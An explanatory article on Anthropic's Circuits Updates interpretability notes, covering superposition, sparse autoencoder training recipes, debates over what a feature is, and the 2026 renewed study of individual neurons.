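# Anthropic's Circuits Updates: preliminary notes, negative results and revised claims in interpretability research

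## What the Circuits Updates are and what a reader needs to know first

The Circuits Updates are collections of short, informal research notes by the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The team published the first issue on 24 May 2023 on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread (a transformer is the type of network behind today's language models), and was still adding issues in October 2026. Each issue contains between one and about eight notes, along with reading lists and other small items.

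The opening paragraph has barely changed in that time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share for "a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper", and the October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeats the request word for word. The same paragraph explains that some notes are early reports on work the team expects to publish at length, while others are minor points that would never make a paper. Citing a note as an established Anthropic finding therefore gives it more weight than the team did. Nor is it a lapse by the team if a later note contradicts an earlier one.

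The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* shows how loose the format is. In one note, Chris Olah and three colleagues proposed a change to the team's main training method and tried it briefly on a one-layer network. They judged the results about as good as usual but said the test was not conclusive. They did not expect to return to the idea for some months and suggested that someone else might like to pursue it. The same issue has a hiring notice, two pages of practical advice on training, and an essay by Tom Henighan on caloric, the weightless fluid that scientists once thought heat was. Henighan argued that caloric theory led Sadi Carnot to the principle behind heat engines even though it was wrong, and that the team's own central hypothesis might also turn out to be wrong and still be worth using.

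According to the hiring notice, the team then had 17 people and estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. Outsiders read the team's half-finished ideas because about a third of the people doing this work were in that one group.

### The Distill precedent

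The format of the Circuits Updates has a precedent in Circuits, a series that ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online machine learning journal known for interactive articles. In the series, Olah and others examined the inner workings of neural networks that recognise images. It mixed short articles with comments from other researchers, so readers could see a claim and the objections to it in one place. On the index page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team names the Distill series as its inspiration and says it would once have submitted its articles to Distill, but built a website instead because the journal had gone on hiatus.

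The inheritance is clearest in the May 2023 issue, which includes a digest of comments on four of the team's earlier papers. Some comments came from people who had reviewed the drafts. Others arrived long after publication, from outsiders or from the authors, and the team worried that nobody would see them. At least one comment qualified a published result. The 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* had reported, as perhaps its most surprising result, that very small networks often arrange the things they store into regular polyhedra. Henighan and Olah wrote in the May issue that this geometry was more sensitive than they had thought to how many things compete for space in the network and how long training lasts, both of which the experimenter chooses. They said they were confused about why the first mattered so much. Their note was two paragraphs long, whereas a journal would have had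 to treat it as a correction or a follow-up paper.

### The publication record

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists a date for each item up to July 2026. The record below uses those dates and adds the October 2026 issue.

| Year | Issues | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May, July | 2 |
| 2024 | January, February, March, April, June, July, August, September | 8 |
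| 2025 | January, April, July, August, September, October, November | 7 |
| 2026 | May, June, October | at least 3 |

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for August 2025 describes the series as "monthly updates", as does the September issue. The series came closest to a monthly schedule in 2024, when an issue came out for every month from January to September except May, when the team released a major paper. Five consecutive monthly issues also came out in the second half of 2025. Otherwise there are long gaps, with no issue between July 2023 and January 2024, or between November 2025 and the May 2026 issue, which was published on 1 June. Recent issues also contain fewer notes, with only one each in May, June and October 2026.

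The number of issues is a poor measure of how much informal work the team was publishing, though, because the same site also carries full papers and stand-alone notes. The full papers are long articles with a complete account of method and evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 20 authors, tests on three Claude models and a code release. The stand-alone notes fall between the papers and the Updates. The team often labels them "preliminary" but publishes them under their own titles. Four came out between October 2024 and February 2025, when only one issue of the Updates appeared, so the team was still writing notes but giving them separate pages.

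Some ideas in the Updates are developed over several publications, though many are never tested in a trained language model. In May 2023 Olah sketched, in a few paragraphs of algebra with no experiment, how the connections between layers might interfere with each other when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In July 2025 the team published a separate note that examined the problem in a toy network. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then trained a very small language model and measured such interference in it, three years after Olah's sketch.

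### Activations, features and superposition

Most of the notes assume the reader knows a few basic ideas. When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called the layer's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call activations opaque to a human reader. The difficulty is that the numbers contain information that people can't read directly from them. An activation can be thought of as a point in space. A list of two numbers gives a point in a plane, and a list of several thousand gives a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

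*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's original plan for making sense of these points, which was to break the network into interpretable components and then explain how they interact. The components are features, which are properties or concepts that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The team has changed its mind more than once about whether this is the right definition, and in May 2023 it admitted that it didn't really know what a feature was. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation, hence the name of the series.

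Researchers first looked for features in individual neurons, meaning the single numbers in the list, and found that some neurons fire for several seemingly unrelated things. These are called polysemantic neurons. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous one, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If that neuron fires, one can't tell which of the two the network has seen.

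The Anthropic team adopted the superposition hypothesis to explain this. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If every feature had its own neuron, a layer with two neurons could hold only two features, one along the direction (1, 0) and one along (0, 1). Under superposition, the layer might also hold a third along (0.6, 0.8). If only this third feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6), so both neurons fire even though neither of the first two features is present. Each neuron is now polysemantic, because it responds to more than one feature. The benefit of the extra feature outweighs this confusion as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and they seldom appear together.

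The early notes take superposition as a working assumption, but it is still a hypothesis. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that it was the wrong explanation for the image network in which the classic examples were found, and blamed flaws in that network's architecture. A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still fire for unrelated things on different occasions, so this result doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons as defined above, but it does make them look less hopeless to study.

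### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, researchers need to read overlapping directions rather than individual neurons, and they have to recover those directions from the activations alone. Dictionary learning is a family of methods that attempt this. In the May 2023 issue, the idea is written as the equation $A = SD$. $A$ is a large table of activations, with one row for each input. $D$ is the dictionary, a list of directions. $S$ records how strongly each direction is present in each input, and most of its entries are zero. Researchers can observe only $A$, so they have to find an $S$ and a $D$ whose product is $A$. Without the requirement that $S$ be mostly zeros, the problem would have endless useless solutions.

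Classical dictionary learning solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation to find the strengths. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to produce them in one step. In the version described in the April 2024 issue, the SAE multiplies an activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and replaces any negative result with zero. This gives a list $f$ of feature activations, usually far longer than $x$. The SAE then multiplies each $f_i$ by that feature's direction and adds the results, plus another constant, to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. In May 2023 Henighan and Olah were undecided between the two approaches. Their worries about classical dictionary learning gave them reason to prefer SAEs, but they had found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to training settings. The SAE later became the team's main tool.

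Training adjusts the SAE to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher chooses. This second term penalizes the use of features, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger.

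In the two-neuron layer, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is again (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can rebuild it exactly as either 2 × (0.6, 0.8) or 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The reconstruction error, the first term of the loss, is zero both times. But the penalty is 2λ for the single feature and 1.2λ + 1.6λ = 2.8λ for the pair, with mixtures of all three directions in between. The penalty therefore favours the explanation with one feature, which is correct if features are sparse. If the first two features in fact occurred together at those strengths, the SAE would get it wrong, and the loss would not reveal the mistake.

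In this example, the SAE could stretch (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 8) and use it at strength 0.2, which would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 0.2λ. To prevent this, the team held every direction to length one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, its first big paper on the method. By April 2024 it was instead multiplying each feature's penalty by the length of its direction, which also prevents this. The penalty also weakens the correct feature. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the SAE uses (0.6, 0.8) at strength 1.9, slightly too weak, because the lower penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error. Researchers call this shrinkage, and the April 2024 issue lists it among the problems still to fix.

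The strength of the sparsity penalty, λ, is a matter of judgement. The same issue reports results for SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on a one-layer transformer. At λ = 2, about 100 features were active on a typical input, and the normalised reconstruction error was 3%. At λ = 10, only 20 were active, which leaves much less for a person to read, but the error rose to 13%. The loss can't be used to choose between these settings, because changing λ changes what the loss measures. The team wrote that it picked the value that gave the most useful features for later analysis.

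The early notes cluster around two full papers that used this method. *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and reported that some of the features seemed relevant to safety. Much of the work between the two papers is in the Updates. The original training setup often produced dead or nearly identical features when the dictionary was very large. In April 2024, the team reported that a revised version could handle several million features without trouble.

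## What counts as a feature, and which early claims were withdrawn

In May 2023 the team admitted that it didn't know what a feature was. This matters in practice because anyone who trains a dictionary has to choose how many directions it will contain. A dictionary with too few will miss some features, and one with too many may split a single real feature into several. Without a definition of "feature", it is hard to tell which of these has happened.

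### Features as the simplest factorization

Trenton Bricken and five colleagues at Anthropic hoped to settle both what a feature is and how many there are. They proposed that features are whatever gives the simplest factorization of the activations, $A = SD$, meaning the one that takes the least information to write down, counting both the dictionary $D$ and the strengths $S$. To measure this, they sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, assigned fewer bits to common values than to rare ones, and added up the bits. A bigger dictionary takes more bits to write down, but it can reduce the bits needed for $S$, because an input that needed three mediocre directions may need only one good one.

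The team tried this on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They projected sparse vectors at random into a 32-dimensional space and ran dictionary learning with many dictionary sizes and penalty strengths. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the best trade-offs came from dictionaries with the true number of directions. They described the solutions as "bouncing" at that size.

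A bounce in a real network would matter much more, because it would suggest that the number of features is a property of the network and not a setting that the researcher picks. The team wrote that it would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. Nobody appears to have found such a bounce. The nearest thing to an attempt is in the January 2024 issue, where Adam Jermyn and four colleagues at Anthropic described earlier work on tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. Many of the directions they found looked interpretable, each matching one way of drawing a digit and pushing the output towards that digit. But the team didn't find the "elbow" it had hoped for, a point past which extra features stop reducing the error by much. Getting the error low took either many features active at once or about as many features as there were images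 in the dataset, in which case the dictionary had simply memorised the data. The team couldn't rule out that its features were just clusters of similar images, and it had the same doubt about its newer results on language models.

The simplest factorization may also not be the true one. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with nine entries could instead have one for each combination, such as "red circle". Smith was making a general point about oversized dictionaries, but we can also apply the May 2023 definition to his example. In 32 dimensions, six directions take 192 numbers to write down, and each input needs two more, one for its colour and one for its shape. Nine directions take 288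 numbers, but each input needs only one more. If we count only these numbers, and suppose that colour and shape are always equally strong, the nine-entry dictionary is simpler once there are more than 96 inputs. The definition could therefore lead to the wrong features, and the result could depend on how much data the researcher had collected.

### Attention head superposition

The May 2023 issue also extended the idea of superposition from neurons to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token position to another. Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan of Anthropic thought a model might store more patterns of attention than it has heads by spreading each pattern over several of them. Their test case was the skip-trigram, written [A]…[B]→[C], in which C comes next if the current token is B and A appeared somewhere earlier.

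To implement both skip-trigrams [0]…[1]→[4] and [0]…[2]→[5], a single head would have to attend to [0] from both [1] and [2], raising only the score of [4] in the first case and only the score of [5] in the second. But what a head copies depends only on the token it attends to, which is [0] both times, so the head would raise [4] and [5] together. The team trained small one-layer transformers on more of these incompatible trigrams than the models had heads, and found each trigram spread over at least two heads. They interpreted this as superposition and urged caution about studying any one head in isolation.

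At that point the team didn't know what algorithm the model was using. Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked it out for a simpler two-head model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). One head always attends from the current token to itself and predicts as if [0] had appeared, so it raises [4] at [1] and [5] at [2]. The other, a cancelling head, attends to [0] and adds nothing if [0] is there. Otherwise it attends to the current token and adds the exact negative of the self-attending head's output. The table uses a made-up boost of 10 to the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities.

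| Did [0] appear earlier? | Current token | Self-attending head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | [1] | +10 to [4] | 0 | +10 to [4] |
| Yes | [2] | +10 to [5] | 0 | +10 to [5] |
| No | [1] | +10 to [4] | −10 to [4] | 0 |
| No | [2] | +10 to [5] | −10 to [5] | 0 |

With ten possible tokens, a logit lead of 10 gives the right one a probability above 99.9%. When the heads' outputs cancel, every token gets 10%, which is correct because the rest of the training data is random.

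Adding more trigrams that begin with [0] doesn't require more heads. This undoes the original argument, which depended on the model having more patterns than heads. The Anthropic team wrote that it was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of its example. Trained models don't separate the roles as neatly as the table does. Their two heads divide the trigrams between them, which may be why the original model looked so tangled.

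Lawrence Chan, another interpretability researcher, said more bluntly that the model had found a natural way to split the task that the team hadn't thought of, and that nothing was in superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) makes the general point that superposition is only one explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe. There are at least three others: the features might be exactly perpendicular but not lined up with the neurons, they might not be linear, or the network might compose its answer without features. Chan wrote the post in about 12 hours, partly in imitation of the Updates, and called it a failed experiment in writing short notes.

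The team kept working on the idea, and in January 2024 Jermyn, Olah and Conerly of Anthropic reported a toy model that was a better example of attention head superposition. They generated data from five attention heads and trained a model with only two to reproduce the result by learning how to mix the five together. The five heads did share the two, and a plot of the mixture showed them arranged much like the features in the team's earlier toy models of superposition. But the researchers had built the five heads into the data, and they gave the model the attention patterns, so it never had to learn where to attend. They also usually saw no superposition unless the information that each head copied was sparse. The result shows that attention heads can be in superposition under favourable conditions, but it left the question of whether heads in language models are to later work.

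### A counterexample that went away and one that didn't

The July 2023 issue also settled a worry about superposition. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, the team had trained a one-layer toy model on datasets of different sizes. The model memorised datasets of up to about 1,000 examples and learned general features from those with more than about 10,000. In between, the team couldn't tell what the model was doing and feared that linear features in superposition couldn't explain it. All the team's work relied on that framework, so a real counterexample would have been serious.

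Jermyn, Olah and Henighan of Anthropic retrained the model with different learning rates and found that the puzzling behaviour was largely a failure of optimization. With better training, memorization gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, 50 times the old threshold for generalization. Above that, the general solution gives a lower loss, and the switch to it is abrupt. The way the model memorizes changes before this switch. Below about 1,000 examples, any two are almost certain to be perpendicular, so the model can store each one separately. With more examples, they begin to overlap, and the model stores clusters of similar examples instead.

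The team concluded that linear features in superposition explained the toy model after all. It attributed the failure to the model having very few dimensions, and expected such failures to be much less common in realistic networks. The revision removed an objection to the framework, but it is not evidence that the framework fits language models.

Six months later the team published a counterexample that it did not explain away. Brian Chen and Olah of Anthropic had trained a one-layer language model while pushing it to keep few neurons active, and had removed the path that normally lets information bypass the neurons. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". No other neuron's firing distinguished the two cases, yet the model predicted words like "was" and "had" after weak firing and "acy" after strong firing.

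This works because the output layer can compare scores that grow at different rates. If the neuron's value is $x$ and three tokens have scores $x$, $3x - 3$ and $5x - 8$, the first token scores highest at $x = 1$, the second at $x = 2$ and the third at $x = 3$. At $x = 2$, for instance, the scores are 2, 3 and 2. The neuron's strength therefore encodes *which* thing is present instead of how much of it there is. Chen and Olah said their changes had severely limited the model's performance, so such neurons are probably rare in ordinary networks. But networks can represent things in a way that doesn't fit the idea that features are directions.

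### From directions to rays

*Toy Models of Superposition* called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. Olah revisited this definition in a July 2024 Anthropic note, prompted by other researchers' work on multidimensional features. He now thought it conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

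Mathematical linearity requires two properties. "Composition as Addition" means that a network represents two features at once by adding their vectors, and "Intensity as Scaling" means that a stronger feature is the same vector made longer. The "diplomacy" neuron violates the scaling property because increasing its activation changes what it represents. Olah considered mathematical linearity a much deeper claim than the claim that features are one-dimensional. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change. If representations aren't mathematically linear, researchers have to revisit basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

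Suppose an image network represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle. A curve at 30° might be (0.87, 0.5) at strength 1 and (1.73, 1) at strength 2. The distance from zero gives the strength and the angle gives the orientation. Each angle defines a ray with a fixed meaning, and each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so Olah could keep most of the older evidence for linear directions. Much of that evidence came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one chosen property from the activations, or from experiments that added a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Both methods would still work on a single ray.

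However, the circle has infinitely many rays. If each one counts as a feature, there is no true number of features, and so no right dictionary size to find. Olah suggested looking for continuity to distinguish a single multidimensional feature from several ordinary ones that occur together. For example, if a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the days form one continuous feature.

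An earlier experiment had suggested that features might be discrete. In May 2023, Olah and Joshua Batson of Anthropic gave a toy network many features spaced evenly around a circle, and saw signs that the network broke the circle into discrete units. They compared this to an image network that uses about ten neurons for curves, each covering a range of orientations, and wondered whether this "emergent discretization" was what people mean by features. They also suspected that part of it was another optimization failure. In the 2024 note, Olah was not at all confident that any of these definitions would last.

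Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function should be able to read off a feature's intensity with only a little noise, but left it out for the time being. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, ask how many neurons a layer needs to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. On the order of $k \log(m/k)$ neurons are enough if any decoding method is allowed, but linear decoding, which Olah's third condition would require, needs more. Even with linear decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which in theory leaves plenty of room for superposition.

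Smith asked how much of a network consists of features. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak version but that the strong version was much more speculative. The successes of dictionary learning can't settle whether the strong version is true, because the method could find many meaningful directions even if the rest of the network worked differently.

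Smith distinguished a further assumption, that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and a person can understand it only by understanding the program. A network might have directions like this counter. It might also encode knowledge without having a direction for it. For example, a chess-playing network could move knights correctly using a collection of heuristics, without a feature for the rule for how knights move.

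If the strong version and the single-meaning assumption both hold, a long enough list of features is a complete description of the model, and researchers could in principle check it for anything dangerous. If either fails, they can still find dangerous features, but they can't conclude that the model is safe because the list contains none. Smith read an illustration in Olah's July 2024 writing as an endorsement of the strong view, but the team's record is more mixed. In its note on handwritten digits six months before Olah's piece, the team had left open whether features were anything more than a useful abstraction.

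### The return to neurons in 2026

Dictionary learning rests on the premise that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be studied directly. Several groups challenged this premise in 2026. In January, researchers reported that, with two changes to the method for finding circuits, circuits made of neurons could be as sparse and as faithful to the model's behaviour as circuits made of SAE features.

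In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned the evidence for superposition more broadly. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first introduced the idea. In that circuit, an image network seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no other published example. Goodfire's preliminary audits of an open language model, Qwen3-32B, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. By comparison, human raters in *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The new percentages depend on what counts as a single job and on how weak an activation is included, and Cammarata warns against taking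 them as precise. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", and whether that is one job or two is partly a matter of taste.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supports the essay with experiments on a newer Qwen model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers at each step, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

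A sparse model can still have many neurons to interpret. At the end of the month, a group writing on LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

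Lisa Dunlap and Jasmine Shone, working at Anthropic through its Fellows Program, looked at what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. When a neuron fires, it multiplies the strength of its firing by its own vector, which is fixed by training. It adds the result to the residual stream, the running total of activations that all the layers share. Because the vector is fixed, a neuron always writes along the same line, even when very different inputs make it fire.

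One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. To read what neurons write, they used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic had recently introduced for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Their figure of about 1% or fewer, for cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, refers to this written output. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, and that many neurons usually help recall a fact, writing concepts that generally relate to it.

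Neurons also seem somewhat useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their function and used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

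These results weaken superposition as an explanation of why neurons look confusing, and so weaken the argument that studying a network at all requires a learned dictionary. Features may still overlap, though. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, and they all write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so most of the neurons' output vectors must overlap with others. Many neurons may write much the same thing. But if more than 4,096 write something distinct, the stream holds more features than dimensions, which is superposition in the original sense, even if every neuron is perfectly readable.

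## Which improvements to dictionary learning held up

Work on learned dictionaries has continued despite the return to neurons, and Anthropic's team was still trying out a new kind of SAE in June 2026. There are at least four ways to judge whether a new dictionary is better than the last. It might reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Its features might be easier for people to interpret, or more useful for a task such as spotting harmful prompts. Or it might be more faithful, meaning that its features correspond to steps the model itself takes. Reconstruction is the easiest of these to measure, so most of the early work went into improving it, but better reconstruction did not always bring gains on the other measures.

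Anthropic's team found SAEs fragile in May 2023 but had chosen them over classical dictionary learning, partly because it worried that a classical algorithm might find features the model doesn't use. Lewis Smith explained this worry in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), a collection of short notes inspired by the Updates. A classical algorithm searches step by step for the best combination of directions to explain an activation, which a language model probably can't do. An SAE finds its features in one simple step, which is closer to what a model could do. The team then had to make SAEs less fragile.

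### Dead features and ghost grads

In very large SAEs, most features hardly ever fired and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, who replicated *Towards Monosemanticity*, noticed that the weights for detecting these features all pointed in nearly the same direction, even across separate training runs. In February 2024, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan of Anthropic attributed this to the SAE's design and training rather than to the language model. Their SAE subtracted a constant from each activation before detecting features, so neurons that were always weakly active gave it a steady input. Putting weight on those neurons could keep a feature off, and the sparsity penalty pushed features to do this before they had learned to represent anything useful.

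A feature that never fires is hard to revive, because small changes to its weights leave its output at zero, so training gets no signal for how to adjust them. The team's first remedy was resampling, which periodically resets dead features to point at data the SAE reconstructs poorly. In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Templeton of Anthropic proposed a replacement called "ghost grads". It runs the dead features separately, using an exponential function that always gives them some output. It then scales their combined output to half the size of the reconstruction error and adds a loss term that trains them to match that error. Few features stayed dead, and often none did. The method roughly doubled the computation, but Jermyn and Templeton thought it was often worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

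A month later, Tom Conerly of Anthropic reported a bug in the code that had treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the loss worse. Conerly added that ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but had made little difference in first tests on larger ones.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind tested ghost grads on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the method usually did worse than resampling. The fewer dead features there were, the harder it pushed each of them, so the last dead feature in a large SAE could get an update orders of magnitude too big. Multiplying the extra term by the fraction of dead features made the method about as good as resampling. With this correction, the bug that treated all features as dead no longer helped. Rajamanoharan guessed that it had helped before by accidentally weakening the push on each feature.

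### The training recipe of April 2024

The February issue also listed several smaller changes to SAE training. In March, Templeton and three colleagues at Anthropic wrote that, after they had fixed bugs and changed other parts of the setup, some of the improvements they had recommended no longer made a meaningful difference. The table shows what happened to the main changes up to the recipe Anthropic published in April, and in one case after it.

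| Change | What it does | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost grads (January) | Trains dead features on the reconstruction error | No longer helped by March; not in the April recipe |
| Beta1 set to 0 (February) | Stops the optimiser from carrying over momentum from earlier steps | No longer helped by March; April uses 0.9 |
| Pruning (February) | Removes features from the dictionary | No longer helped by March; not in the April recipe |
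| Directions of length one or less (February) | Lets unproductive features have shorter directions | April removes the limit and multiplies each feature's penalty by its length |
| No constant subtracted before encoding (February) | Removes the term behind the shared direction of dead features | Still in the April recipe |
| Tanh penalty (February) | Penalises strong features less, to reduce shrinkage | Dropped in February; back in use by January 2025 |

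Google DeepMind tried three of the February changes. Setting beta1 to 0 sometimes helped and never hurt, so the team adopted it. Loosening the limit on length made no difference, and removing the constant was neutral or slightly harmful.

Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic thought that the new treatment of length was probably their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost grads. But the team hadn't tested every decision separately, so the April results show that the method works as a whole but give little evidence about what each decision contributed.

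Anthropic's team judged changes by the training loss and was generally excited by anything that consistently lowered it by at least 1%. The number of active features was a less reliable measure. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many features cut that number by 30%, which would look like a big improvement on its own, but changed both parts of the loss by less than 1%. The team admitted that it had worked on lowering the loss without dealing with the fact that low loss wasn't its real aim.

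Using the loss this way also let the team use small training runs to choose settings for larger ones. In the same issue, Jack Lindsey and colleagues noted that the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with fixed compute, a bigger dictionary leaves fewer steps. They varied both on a four-layer transformer to find the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The team later used the April recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the link between loss and useful features was imperfect and might not hold at large enough scale.

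Even as a measure of reconstruction, the loss reflects both the quality of the dictionary and that of the encoder, the part of the SAE that decides which entries to use. At Google DeepMind, Smith separated the two by keeping the dictionaries from several trained SAEs and replacing their encoders with a stronger algorithm for choosing features. The best dictionary came from an SAE that had used about 99 features at a time. Even when the algorithm could use far fewer, this dictionary did better than those trained for that level of sparsity. This suggests training with a weak sparsity penalty and reducing the number of active features afterwards. Smith found no obvious difference in how interpretable the results were, but had inspected only a few features by hand.

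### When better scores made features harder to read

The tanh penalty is the clearest case of a dictionary improving by one standard and getting worse by another. The usual penalty grows in proportion to a feature's strength, which is why strong features shrink. Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic replaced it with $(A/B)\tanh(Bx)$, where $x$ is the feature's strength and $A$ and $B$ are constants. With $A = 1$ and $B = 4$, the penalty at strength 0.1 is 0.095, close to the usual 0.1. At strength 2 it is 0.25 instead of 2, and it barely increases beyond that.

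For a given number of active features, the new SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. Researchers measure this by replacing the model's real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how well the model still predicts text. But the new SAEs' features were much harder to interpret. Many fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs, and no setting the team tried got rid of them. The team put the idea aside without knowing why it had failed.

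Other groups proposed different ways to reduce shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is. Anthropic's team looked at both in June 2024. Designs like these usually gave lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features, but so had the tanh penalty. The team had no systematic way to check whether the features from these designs were easier to interpret.

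Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic described two automated tests in August 2024. In the first, Claude writes one sentence that involves a concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis, and another that is as similar as possible without it. The researchers take a feature that fires on only one of the sentences, show Claude texts that strongly activate it, and ask which sentence made it fire. A "flower" feature that fires on one flower but not another would do badly. In the second test, the researchers show Claude examples for two features and one new text, and ask which feature the text activates. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

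The team used these tests to compare six types of SAE on a medium-sized model, with about 260,000 features in the standard version and Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. It trusted only the scores that improved when a standard SAE's loss improved. Because this choice assumed that lower loss gives better features, the scores are poor evidence for that claim. They are more informative about how the designs compare, since that comparison played no part in the choice. All the newer designs beat the standard SAE, but the differences among them were too small for the tests to rank them. The team suggested choosing among them by other properties, such as ease of use.

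Tests like these may also favour simple features. Tom Lieberum of Google DeepMind had found that a language model was good at explaining features that fire on a single token, but not features that depend on several earlier words. An SAE that learned more simple features and fewer subtle ones could therefore score better while becoming less useful, though DeepMind had not seen this happen.

The tanh penalty did well in the August comparison. Its frequent features were now about as common and as readable as those of the other new designs. The team guessed that the April recipe had fixed the problem, but hadn't run experiments to check. By January 2025, the recipe of Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic combined a tanh penalty with JumpReLU, which ignores a feature unless its activation exceeds a threshold learned in training. Dead features were still a problem, so the new recipe applied a very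 small penalty to features that didn't fire, to push them towards firing, and set the starting values so that roughly 10,000 features were active on each input.

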